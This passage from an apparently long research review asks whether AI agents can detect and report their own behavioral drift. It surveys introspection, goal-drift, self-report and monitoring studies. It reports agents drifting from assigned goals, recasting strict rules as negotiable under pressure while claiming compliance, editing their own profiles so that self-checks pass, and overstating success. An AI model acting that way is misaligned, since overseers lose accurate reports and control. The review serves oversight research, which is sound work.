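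2. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials but not in others. The model must say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, the software adds the vector to its activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activations at the chosen layer, *v* is the vector for bread, and *α* sets the strength of the injection. In control trials, *α* is zero.

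An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before using the injected word. The order matters because injecting a concept such as bread can make a model write about bread whether or not it detects the injection. After mentioning bread for no apparent reason, the model could infer the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the commercial models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, so their false alarm rates are probably below 3%. Opus's balanced accuracy was therefore about 60%, or somewhat higher if it also detected some injections but named the wrong concept. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode",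 because the task never appeared in the model's training and the model had to do all the introspection in a single pass through its layers.

Opus usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes an injection affected its answer even when it denied noticing one. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, it reported no injected thought and then remarked on how calm the ocean was.

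An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while Opus answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Opus did much worse when nobody explained the experiment. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, a *d*′ of about 0.64. Only two of the 50 answers given during injections showed any sign of the injected concept. A supervisor who asks the refund agent "Is anything different today?" is closer to this situation, because they don't know what kind of disturbance to describe.

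### Accepting an inserted word

Lindsey also used injection to study how a model decides whether it meant to write something. He inserted the word "bread" as Opus's reply at a point where it made no sense, and in the next turn Opus called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the inserted word. This time, Opus accepted the word as intentional.

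The text was the same in both conversations, so an outsider reading it would have had no reason to change the verdict. Opus must have drawn on its earlier activations. G. and Lindsey's "Haggis is" experiment gave a similar result in Llama.

Of the injection experiments, this one comes closest to self-monitoring, because the model compares something in its own turn with what it had been about to do. But the model can be fooled, as Opus was when it accepted the planted word. The comparison also works only within the current conversation. The effect peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts did, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different processes.

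### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), looked for the mechanisms behind these reports in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. They scored whether the model detected an injected concept separately from whether it named the concept. Naming is less impressive, because adding the vector for bread in a late layer makes the model more likely to write "bread" anyway. To detect the injection, the model has to recognize that its internal state doesn't fit the rest of the context.

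The researchers traced detection to two groups of features, which are components of the model's activity that respond to particular conditions. "Gate" features promote the default answer, "no". "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond more strongly to larger disturbances and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other features in later layers, so a model can correctly report a disturbance and still be wrong about its content.

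Macar and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that some vectors happen to point in a direction that favors the answer "yes", and found that a single direction explains only part of the ability. They first identified the direction that separates easily detected concepts from the others on average. Giving the easy concepts the hard ones' values along that direction reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping the easy concepts' own values along it and replacing everything else also reduced detection, to 44.4%.

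The ability also depends on how developers trained the model. The table gives rates for three versions of Gemma 3 27B.

| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training as an assistant | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model answered yes about equally often with and without an injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the researchers could test each stage of training. The ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

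Macar and colleagues suspected that assistants also learn to deny having thoughts, and that this hides what they can detect. They removed the direction in the activations that drives refusals. The last row of the table shows the results. The large improvement may reflect only a greater willingness to report. The new rates give a *d*′ of about 1.8. The original assistant would have had the same *d*′ if its actual false alarm rate were about 0.1%, which a test could easily measure as zero.

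A second intervention is more likely to have raised sensitivity. The researchers trained a single vector to add to the model's activations. Detection of concepts not used in that training rose by 75 percentage points, with no increase in false alarms. Like an introspection adapter, the vector shows what a model can learn to report, but the refund agent would have to report on its own behavior without either.

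### Tampering or an odd prompt

Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, must depend on that state, and must not be inferred from the model's own output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, such as a representation of having a thought about bread, rather than from an impulse to say "bread". He acknowledged that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

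In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The system must have privileged access to its own states, and its report must come from second-order computation, meaning a representation about another representation. The second condition excludes, for example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. Such a program could detect injections reliably and would have privileged access, but it would not represent its own state as a state.

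Some apparent successes fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences about everyday actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and the model learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained simple classifiers on the same number of examples, using only the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers derived labels from the activations in an arbitrary way, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

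They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The task was to predict how strongly a model held to a fact it knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the contradiction itself, matched or beat the models. The models could therefore have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

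Concept injection meets the first condition because the input is the same with and without the injection. But Lindsey compared altered trials only with normal ones. In that comparison, a model that detects that someone altered its activations gives the same answers as one that detects only that something is unusual.

To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both also reported an injected thought in many gaslight trials. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With this option available, Llama did about as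 well as chance and leaned toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

This is a serious problem for the claim that models can recognize interference with their activations. It matters less to a supervisor who only wants to know that something is wrong, since an alarm that responds to any irregularity can still be useful. But the refund agent gets unusual input every day, and a customer who writes in verse or pastes in song lyrics could set off the same alarm as real tampering.

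Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel do not conclude that models lack introspection, and expect that training could teach a model to separate the two kinds of interference. They also could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

### Replies and replications

Macar and colleagues partly answer this objection. The circuit they found shows that detection is more than a bias toward "yes" and depends on an identifiable process inside the model. But its evidence carriers respond to disturbances in many directions, which is roughly what a general detector of irregularities would need, so the circuit is compatible with both accounts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel cite the work as a first step toward the internal evidence they ask for.

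In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while models read a sentence. All of the models named the concept well above chance when asked about their thoughts, and still copied the sentence correctly when asked for the text. So they did not simply mistake the injection for extra words in the text. The gaslight test is harder because the prompt puts the concept in the model's activations.

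A reader's comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposes a test that a model could not pass through a general bias toward answering "yes". The experimenter injects a concept into one of five sentences, and the model must say which one. The commenter reports that accuracy rises with model size and argues that success must involve genuine access to internal states. Success does require information that the text lacks, but the altered sentence might just stand out, as a misspelled one would. The test therefore needs a control condition, such as one in which a sentence is merely strange.

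Attempts to repeat the original experiment on open models have produced mixed results. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reproduced the pattern in a Llama model, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in a much larger one. The scoring may explain the difference, because the larger model's test applied a strict criterion to whole answers, while Singh and colleagues scored only whether the model reported an injection. The null-result paper suggests that something in Anthropic's training may make Claude different. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also shifts open models toward "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that these models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

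The widest replication, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), reproduced the existing experiments on many models and tested how far explanations that don't involve introspection could account for the results. It also examined how accurate answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. This habit complicates the scores, since a model that always denies having thoughts will raise no false alarms but will also fail to report injections it might have registered.

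Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and judges that other factors can explain much of what looked like introspection. His conclusion depends partly on the assumption that nobody should expect current training to produce introspection by default, so an adequate simpler explanation counts against it. Someone who expected introspection from the start could read the same results as inconclusive. Shiller agrees that the results don't settle whether the strongest candidates for introspection have it. Those are commercial models that only their developers can test in this way. He argues that because open models show similar effects for apparently ordinary reasons, researchers with access to the commercial models must now show that theirs are different.

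### One run and a month of behavior

Even a future model that detected every disturbance in its activations would have trouble with the supervisor's question. It would detect irregularities by comparing its present state with what is normal for it, and an update can change what is normal. If new weights make the refund agent approve every damaged-goods claim, approval becomes its normal behavior, and there may be nothing unusual in its activations to detect. Injection is a sudden disturbance from outside, so it poorly represents a change of habit.

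A habit also spans many situations, and, as Blandfort and Pawar suggested, the activations at any one moment may not encode how often the behavior occurs across them. Training experience does not seem to give models this knowledge either. Variengien points out that developers train the latest models on millions of attempts at very hard tasks, yet the models underestimate what they can do, as if they had no memory of those attempts.

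*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more optimistic. It defines introspection as reasoning about one's own policy, the rule that determines how likely a model is to give each response to each input. This is much closer to what the supervisor wants to know than whether a model can detect an injected concept. On a benchmark built around this definition, leading models showed privileged access to their own policies, although their performance did not transfer easily between tasks. The finding of privileged access conflicts with the poor forecasts of rates in *Strangers to Themselves*. But even a model that knew its present policy perfectly would also need to know how it behaved at other times to judge its consistency.

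Suppose two shops use agents that run on the same model, with the same instructions and no notes from earlier sessions. The first shop switched to this model last week from a version that refunded far fewer customers, while the second has used it all year. Both supervisors ask, "Do you still handle refund disputes as you did last month?" The correct answer is "no" in the first shop and "yes" in the second. But the weights and the text are identical, so the two agents have the same activations and the same probability of answering "yes", apart from the tiny rounding differences that affect any run. Across many such pairs, the agents would report a change equally often whether or not one had occurred, so their *d*′ would be zero however well they could read their own activations.

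An introspection adapter would not help here either. It is trained to compare a model with one particular original, so it would describe the same difference in both shops, including the one where nothing had changed since last month.

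## Drift in long-running agents

An agent can't learn from its activations how it behaved last month, so evidence of change has to come from records or repeated tests. Researchers have used both to measure how far agents drift during long sessions and between sessions. Nearly all of them measured drift from outside, and only two of the studies below asked the agent anything like the supervisor's question.

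### Long coding sessions

The most realistic measurements come from programmers' everyday work. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 sessions that volunteers had recorded with Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. The longest session contained 2,484 user messages. To measure drift, the researchers copied the conversation up to some point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. Asking the question in the original session could have changed the model's later behavior, as happened with questionnaires.

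The researchers asked 25 questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", both after the real session and after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant, which typically says that it has no preferences. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

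In the main comparison, 23 models each answered questions at up to 12 points in one very long session. On the five questions about coding, 17 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. One model disclaimed any preference after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. The form of answers also changed. When told to output only a single command, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote nearly seven times as much after the coding session as after the filler.

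The size of the drift is less certain than its existence. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of only 0.165 across all 57 sessions. When Ding and colleagues compared five judge models, the judges disagreed about whether the average gap was positive, but they agreed better on which models drifted more than others. Newer models are not all steadier, since tests added in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The main comparison used a session that Claude had written, so it shows how other companies' models respond to another model's transcript.

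Drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly after that. It persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average. Compaction can therefore remove the early turns an agent would need for comparison without removing the drift.

Many of the 25 questions asked the model to describe itself, for example whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs, so much of the measured drift is in self-reports. None asked whether the model had changed. A supervisor who questions the refund agent at the start of one session and at the end of another could get different self-descriptions even if the agent handled disputes identically in both. Answers to factual questions drifted less. Among six models that drifted, the gap was 0.09 on questions such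 as "What is your name?" and 0.61 on the coding questions.

### Drift away from a goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures what agents do by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the other goal but never instructed the agent to adopt it.

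The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent put toward its assigned goal in a run without pressure, minus the share under pressure. An agent that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Stressing that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly. With such a prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues did not ask the agents whether they had drifted, and they chose stock trading partly to avoid relying on models' statements about their own goals.

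*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models resist the same pressure. Over 30 trading periods, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted during its own 30 periods. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly made it worse. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment.

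When the shop upgrades its refund agent, the new model may continue the old one's bad behavior if it takes over unfinished conversations, even though it would have behaved well from a fresh start. How much carries over may depend on the task, since a smaller experiment on hospital triage showed a different pattern from the one on stock trading.

Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. In other experiments, models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. For example, they bought suitable stocks with new money but kept the unsuitable ones they already held. Some of this may be misunderstanding rather than drift, because GPT-5-mini stopped keeping unsuitable stocks once it was told explicitly in the prompt that the goal applied to existing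 holdings.

The researchers measured all of this from trades and did not ask the agents whether they had changed. The transcripts suggest that asking could mislead a supervisor, because an agent that can correctly state its current goal will probably say that it is pursuing it. The supervisor would have to check the agent's holdings to find out whether it was.

Drift in tool use may also build up more gradually than drift in conversational style. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) used only logs to compare agents' tool calls with the usual sequence for each task. It reports that one unusual call raised the probability that the next would also be unusual by about 21 percentage points in runs that succeeded and 25 points in runs that failed. The gap between successful and failed runs was small at first and grew steadily. An agent that compared only its last few steps could therefore miss a large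 change since the start.

### The reasons agents give

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded what agents wrote just before they gave in to temptation. Their task imitates a well-known experiment with children. At each of 20 steps, the agent could eat a marshmallow and end the run with one point, or keep waiting and get two points at the end. They ran the task 84,540 times with eight models, mostly small or old ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The agent ate the marshmallow early in about one run in six.

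A language model sorted the agents' explanations into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers. The most common categories were impulse or craving (37.4%), weighing costs against benefits (34.4%), rules and self-control (12.8%) and fatigue (10.6%). Impulse fell from 42.6% of explanations early in the run to 16.0% late in the run. By then, weighing costs against benefits was the most common reason, at 42.4%, and fatigue had risen to 19.7%.

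These explanations are doubtful evidence of what caused the behavior. Seeing what others had done barely changed how often agents gave way, yet 5.0% of the explanations in that condition cited the others' behavior. Models also have no energy to run out of, and Bogdanov and colleagues think it most likely that they have learned how people talk about self-control. Assigned personas strongly affected both the behavior and the reasons agents gave. Agents playing a child had almost nine times the odds of giving way at each step as agents playing an adult. Those playing a child mostly cited impulse, while those playing a senior mostly cited costs and benefits.

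Explanations with more words such as "because" and "but" contradicted themselves more often (1.89% in the top quarter, 0.43% in the bottom). The correlation is very weak (0.04) and may be partly an artifact, since an explanation that weighs both options tends to contain both "but" and statements on each side.

Nobody asked these agents whether they had changed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes behavior that could make an agent's answer to that question wrong. Under time pressure, agents that could not finish a task within the rules began to describe a strict rule as a negotiable guideline. A refund agent that did this could break the refund policy and sincerely report that it was still following the policy.

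### Notes and self-descriptions

Drift within a conversation ends with the session, unless the agent writes some of it down. Many agents keep notes, and some also have a profile, a description of their character that the software loads into every session. An agent that can edit these texts writes part of its own future instructions. An edited profile changes how the agent acts, which changes what it records in its notes, and the notes influence later sessions.

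*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring the original profile undoes such a change. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Its original profile called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited profile was active, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence and could save notes about them. Tallam then restored the original profile but kept the notes. A judge model scored the agent's answers on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

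| Profile and notes | Strength of the decisive style | Fit with the current profile |
|---|---|---|
| Original profile, no notes | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited profile, no notes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited profile, with notes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original profile restored, notes kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

About two thirds of the change in behavior remained after the profile was restored ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68), but a supervisor who compared the restored profile with the original would have found no difference.

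The study used five tasks and one family of models, so it demonstrates the effect but does not reliably estimate it. The notes also recorded that users liked quick answers, so the agent may have been following their stated preferences. To separate this from the effect of the edited profile, Tallam would have needed to test an agent with the original profile on the same users.

The last column shows why an agent that checks itself against its own profile can find itself consistent. In the second and third rows, the agent's behavior had changed as much as the scale allowed, yet it fit the current profile perfectly. Suppose the refund agent changes "always check the receipt" in its profile to "check the receipt if something looks wrong," and then pays most claims without checking. Its recent decisions will match its profile. The supervisor wants to know how much the agent's behavior has changed,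 but this check compares its current behavior with a profile that has also changed.

A copy of the original profile that the agent can't edit would help it notice drift. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and with personalities from helpful to ruthless, compete for water. Each has a fixed original profile and an editable current one. When an agent has accumulated enough important memories, the software shows it both profiles and prompts it to decide whether it has changed.

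This comes close to the supervisor's question, but the researchers did not check the answers against the agents' actions. They warn that an edited profile does not show changed behavior. Across nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run without completing a trade. The prompt may have encouraged such language, since showing an agent two versions of itself suggests that it ought to have changed.

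The number of revisions also seemed to depend on how readily the software prompted them. In three short runs with 25 agents each, five agents revised their profiles at the lowest memory threshold, two at the middle threshold and one at the highest. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but a supervisor who asks more often should expect more reports of change. Early deaths distort the record too, because agents had to survive long enough to reflect. In one set of three longer runs, only three of 75 agents survived to the end.

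### Comparing predictions with the log

Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, gave an agent a record of its conduct instead of a profile. The agent read about a social situation and predicted what it would do. It then received new information in stages and acted. Finally, it received its prediction and the record of its action, and had to identify and explain any differences. Of the 108 sequences, 83 were complete.

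People checked by hand all ten complete sequences for one situation, an unexpected dinner invitation. In seven of them, the agent predicted that it would decline but then attended, usually briefly or with conditions. It correctly described all seven reversals and the three sequences without one. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 59% and the true false alarm rate as high as 71% (the limits of 95% confidence intervals). The results also may not hold for other situations.

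Elsewhere, the agent misstated what it had predicted about an afternoon report in one sequence and confused a private message with a public reply in another. Lan examined these two as examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

The agent's overall verdicts were much less useful than its specific descriptions. It labeled only three of the 83 sequences "changed," so it gave at least four of the seven reversals another label even though it described them correctly. Lan explains that the labels concern whether the agent kept to its guiding principles. The refund agent might likewise say it has been consistent because it has always tried to be fair, even though its own account of the log shows that it now refuses claims it used to pay. A supervisor should therefore ask the agent which decisions differ rather than whether it has been consistent.

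These reversals were also reasonable responses to new information, and the agent had both texts in front of it. A gradual change across hundreds of disputes would be harder to find. The experiment did not compare the agent with an outside reader, though the people who verified the reversals could evidently find them in the same records.

### Detectors outside the agent

Other models can find drift in logs without the agent's help. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), GPT-5.4 read the role, task and actions of agents that had departed from their assignments, and marked the step where each departure began. On a sample of 21 runs, it matched the reference label 63.2% of the time and came within one step 84.2% of the time. The researchers had caused each departure by inserting an instruction at a particular step, so the change was probably more abrupt than ordinary drift.

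Logs can also reveal a model's lasting habits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes 27,803 runs by 80 models and finds stable traits attributable to the model after accounting for differences in the task and surrounding software. A team could measure these traits before and after an update. Neither study relied on agents' reports about themselves.

Some products described as drift detectors measure something else. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, presents a tool for coding agents that compares each message from the user with two lists of sentences, one describing good working habits and the other describing known mistakes. It represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and computes

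drift score = (similarity to the three closest good habits) − (similarity to the three closest mistakes)

When a score is low, the software adds a warning to the agent's instructions. On 100 invented messages, the tool separated good from bad with an AUROC of 0.84, which rose to 0.92 after Wang improved the lists by studying the tool's errors on those same messages. The abstract reports 0.83 on messages from real sessions, but the section on that test lists the results as pending.

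The more basic limitation is that the tool scores the user's messages and doesn't process the agent's replies. If an update made the refund agent refuse every claim, the same customer messages would still get the same scores. The tool may still help by warning an agent about risky requests, but a supervisor can't use it to determine whether the agent's behavior has changed.

### What the agent adds

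An agent could supply information that an incomplete log lacks. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent that selected people from a database and emailed them, while messages pressed it to reach more people than it was allowed to contact. In all 15 runs, the agent made at least one search that dropped a required restriction, but it went on to contact people outside the permitted group in only two. A supervisor who saw only the sent emails would have missed the drift in the other 13 runs, all of which could have been caught by also checking the searches.

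The agent could have told the supervisor about those searches while the session was open, but software can also record them without relying on the agent to mention them. Once the session has closed, an agent without notes has no information about searches missing from the log.

An outside analyst predicted models' behavior from their histories better than the models did, so an agent may not be the best interpreter of its own log, even a complete one. However, models' explanations of their own individual decisions help observers slightly more than other models' explanations do, so it might be worth asking the agent why a particular refund went wrong.

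None of the drift studies compared how well an agent and an outside reader, given the same log, could tell whether the agent's behavior had changed. Ding and colleagues' method would make this comparison fairly easy. Researchers could copy a long session, ask the copy whether its answers have changed since the beginning, and compare its reply with the measured drift. They could then ask another model the same question after it had read the same transcript.

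## Self-reported stability as oversight evidence

A supervisor can ask the refund agent whether its behavior has changed and get an answer in seconds, while rerunning a few hundred old disputes takes time and money. The answer's usefulness depends on how often the agent reports real changes and how often it reports changes that did not happen. Researchers disagree about how far to trust self-reports, partly because they have studied different kinds of self-report.

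### Three positions

Vaugrante and colleagues take the most favorable view of self-reports. They argue that developers can learn something about a model's safety by questioning it, and that a self-aware model might disclose a harmful policy it learned in training. In their experiments, a model's choices in hypothetical scenarios tracked its measured harmfulness better than its self-descriptions did, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.79 respectively. On this view, self-reports are an easily obtained signal that can supplement behavioral tests but not replace them, since the self-ratings of some realigned models recovered much further than their behavior did.

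Blandfort and Pawar argue in *Strangers to Themselves* that overseers should discount models' self-reports, because these reports mostly reflect general knowledge about AI assistants, shifted in a flattering direction. They say nobody should be reassured when a model says "I would not." When overseers can't test a model directly, they recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general.

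Self-reports did carry some information. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves added a little to what other models' behavior already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.20), though skill at reading the items could explain that. Self-reports also matched behavior better when models chose between two situations (an average correlation of 0.22) than when they had to state a rate (0.04). A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking which of two kinds of dispute the agent is more likely to mishandle than by asking how often it mishandles each.

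A third position is that admissions of change should count for more than assurances of stability. Neither paper proposes this rule, but the flattering shift gives a reason for it. If models tend to understate their faults, an admission is less likely than an assurance to result from that tendency. Courts reason similarly when they give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker's interests.

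### What a report does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much weight each answer deserves. The supervisor starts with some probability that the agent has changed, converts it to odds, and multiplies by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the agent gives that answer when it has changed with how often it gives it when it has not:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is *H*/*F* for the answer "changed" and (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*) for "unchanged", where *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate.

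Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that last week's update changed how the agent handles refunds. The agent detects 35% of real changes. The table shows the result for false alarm rates of 0% and 5%.

| | No false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "unchanged" | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Probability of a change after "unchanged" | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of "changed" | Infinite | 7 |
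| Probability of a change after "changed" | 100% | 63.6% |

An assurance of stability barely helps in either case, because the agent gives the same assurance after 65% of real changes. An admission of change is very informative, but its value depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which no finite test can show to be exactly zero. An admission would raise the probability of a real change to 95% if that rate were 0.5%, and to 90% if it were 1%.

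The 35% comes from the experiments on inserted text, where Claude Opus 4.5 reported that share of the passages placed at the start of its answers and raised no false alarms. Neither those experiments nor the studies of long-running agents provided a measured rate for drift. For an agent with no record of its past, the two-shop example implies that *H* and *F* are equal. Both likelihood ratios are then 1, so the supervisor's estimate stays at 20% whatever the agent replies.

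If an agent did report 35% of its real changes and wrongly report a change in only 5% of other cases, its reports could help the supervisor decide what to check. In 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a real change. The agent would report a change in 110 situations and be right in 70 of them. Rerunning old disputes in those 110 cases would find 70 changes, compared with about 22 in 110 cases chosen at random. This is a good argument for treating self-reports as a signal that takes little effort to collect. But a supervisor who ran tests only after the agent reported a change would miss the other 130 changes.

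Reports can also be combined with a behavioral test. Suppose a set of reruns detects 80% of changes with a 5% false alarm rate. If it finds nothing, the probability of a change falls from 20% to 5%. If the agent also reports no change, the probability falls only to 3.5%. If the agent instead reports a change, the probability rises to 27%, which might justify running more disputes. These figures assume the agent and the test make mistakes independently.

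An admission of change deserves more weight than an assurance of stability only when the agent is reluctant to report change. An agent might report change after 95% of real changes but also 65% of the time when nothing has changed. Its admission would raise the supervisor's estimated probability of change from 20% to only 27%, while its assurance would lower it to 3.4%. The supervisor therefore needs to know both error rates before deciding which answer deserves more weight.

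### Grading every report against an outcome

In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) measured such errors using Contexto, a word game in which software could check every report. The game ranks each guess by its similarity to a hidden target word. The target has rank 1, and bad guesses can have ranks above 70,000.

Three language models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, each proposed words in an evolutionary search, which keeps the best proposals so far and asks the model to vary or combine them. With each proposal, the model gave the probability that the proposal would rank in the top 100 and a reason for choosing it. The experiments, including a version of the task without evolutionary search, produced 12,249 reports, nearly all of which could be graded.

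| Model | Average stated chance of reaching the top 100 | Actual share | AUROC of stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 0.655 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.717 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 0.625 |

The models overstated their success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3, and did so at every confidence level they used. Their reports still contained some information. Gemma was the best at giving higher confidence to better guesses, even though its probabilities were the furthest from the truth. A supervisor who had measured Gemma's errors could read its "75%" as roughly 12% and use its ranking of the proposals. The same correction would be wrong for another model.

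Pan and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasons affected later behavior. Prompts for a variation on an earlier proposal included the reason the model had given for that proposal. The researchers replayed 754 of these steps with the original reason, an unrelated one, filler text of the same length, or no reason. The original reason did not detectably improve the next guess, and the confidence intervals rule out a benefit of more than about 250 ranks. Likewise, the refund agent's stored explanation of why it refuses certain claims could have little to do with whether it refuses the next one. But the models wrote each reason after choosing the words, so the result does not apply to reasoning that comes before an action.

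The search kept better guesses, but it did not favor guesses with more accurate reports. Across 1,018 pairs, each made up of a proposal and a later variation on it, the correlation between the errors in their stated probabilities was −0.02. Pan and colleagues conclude that optimizing for success does not by itself improve reporting. This part of the study is limited because one model with unchanged weights wrote all the proposals in a run, and selecting among a model's guesses is very different from training it on its successes.

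None of these reports was about stability, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The study is more useful for its method, which compares every report, including those about failures, with an outcome that the model did not produce.

### Giving an auditor the target's self-report

Self-reports can also be judged by whether they help with a practical task. Zeng and colleagues tested this with an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that tried to provoke unsafe behavior from other models in conversations of up to ten turns. Before some audits, the target model read the scenario description and answered three questions about where it was uncertain, what it might overlook and what kind of pressure might make it misbehave. The auditor received the answers, but the target kept no memory of giving them. A judge model then scored the target's behavior in 100 scenarios without seeing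 the self-reports.

The self-reports appeared to help the auditor slightly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and a little more after those models were trained to predict their own behavior. Most of the differences were within the confidence intervals, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. GPT-OSS-20B did not fit the pattern, because the training made it behave worse even in audits without a self-report.

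A second judge checked whether the reports were correct and whether the auditor had used them. Before any special training, the auditor built its approach on the report in 69% of scenarios for Llama, 75% for GPT-OSS and 89% for Qwen. When the target misbehaved, at least one of its predicted weaknesses matched what happened in only 52% to 56% of cases. With Llama and GPT-OSS, the auditor tended to rely on the reports more after the training, even where their accuracy fell, although these shifts were small compared with the uncertainty. An overseer who trusts a report because it is specific could also end up relying on an inaccurate one.

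The experiment compared audits with and without the target's self-report. It did not test giving the auditor another model's list of likely weaknesses, so even a clear benefit could have come from having more ideas to try rather than from the target's self-knowledge.

Zeng and colleagues also compared self-reports with records of results. Claude Opus 4.6 revised the instructions for a model rating chatbot answers on qualities such as helpfulness. In each of five rounds, Opus received either the rater's results or the rater's account of how it made its decisions. For every rater without special training, including three commercial Claude models, Opus wrote better instructions when it received the results. The accounts often described conflicts between the instructions that had not affected the ratings, so Opus fixed the wrong problem.

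Training in self-prediction could make the accounts more useful than the results in all three open model families. In two of the families, only the best of 13 training methods achieved this, and the researchers picked that method using this same comparison, so chance may have contributed. For now, a supervisor who can have only one should choose the refund agent's recent decisions over its account of them.

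### When measured error rates stop applying

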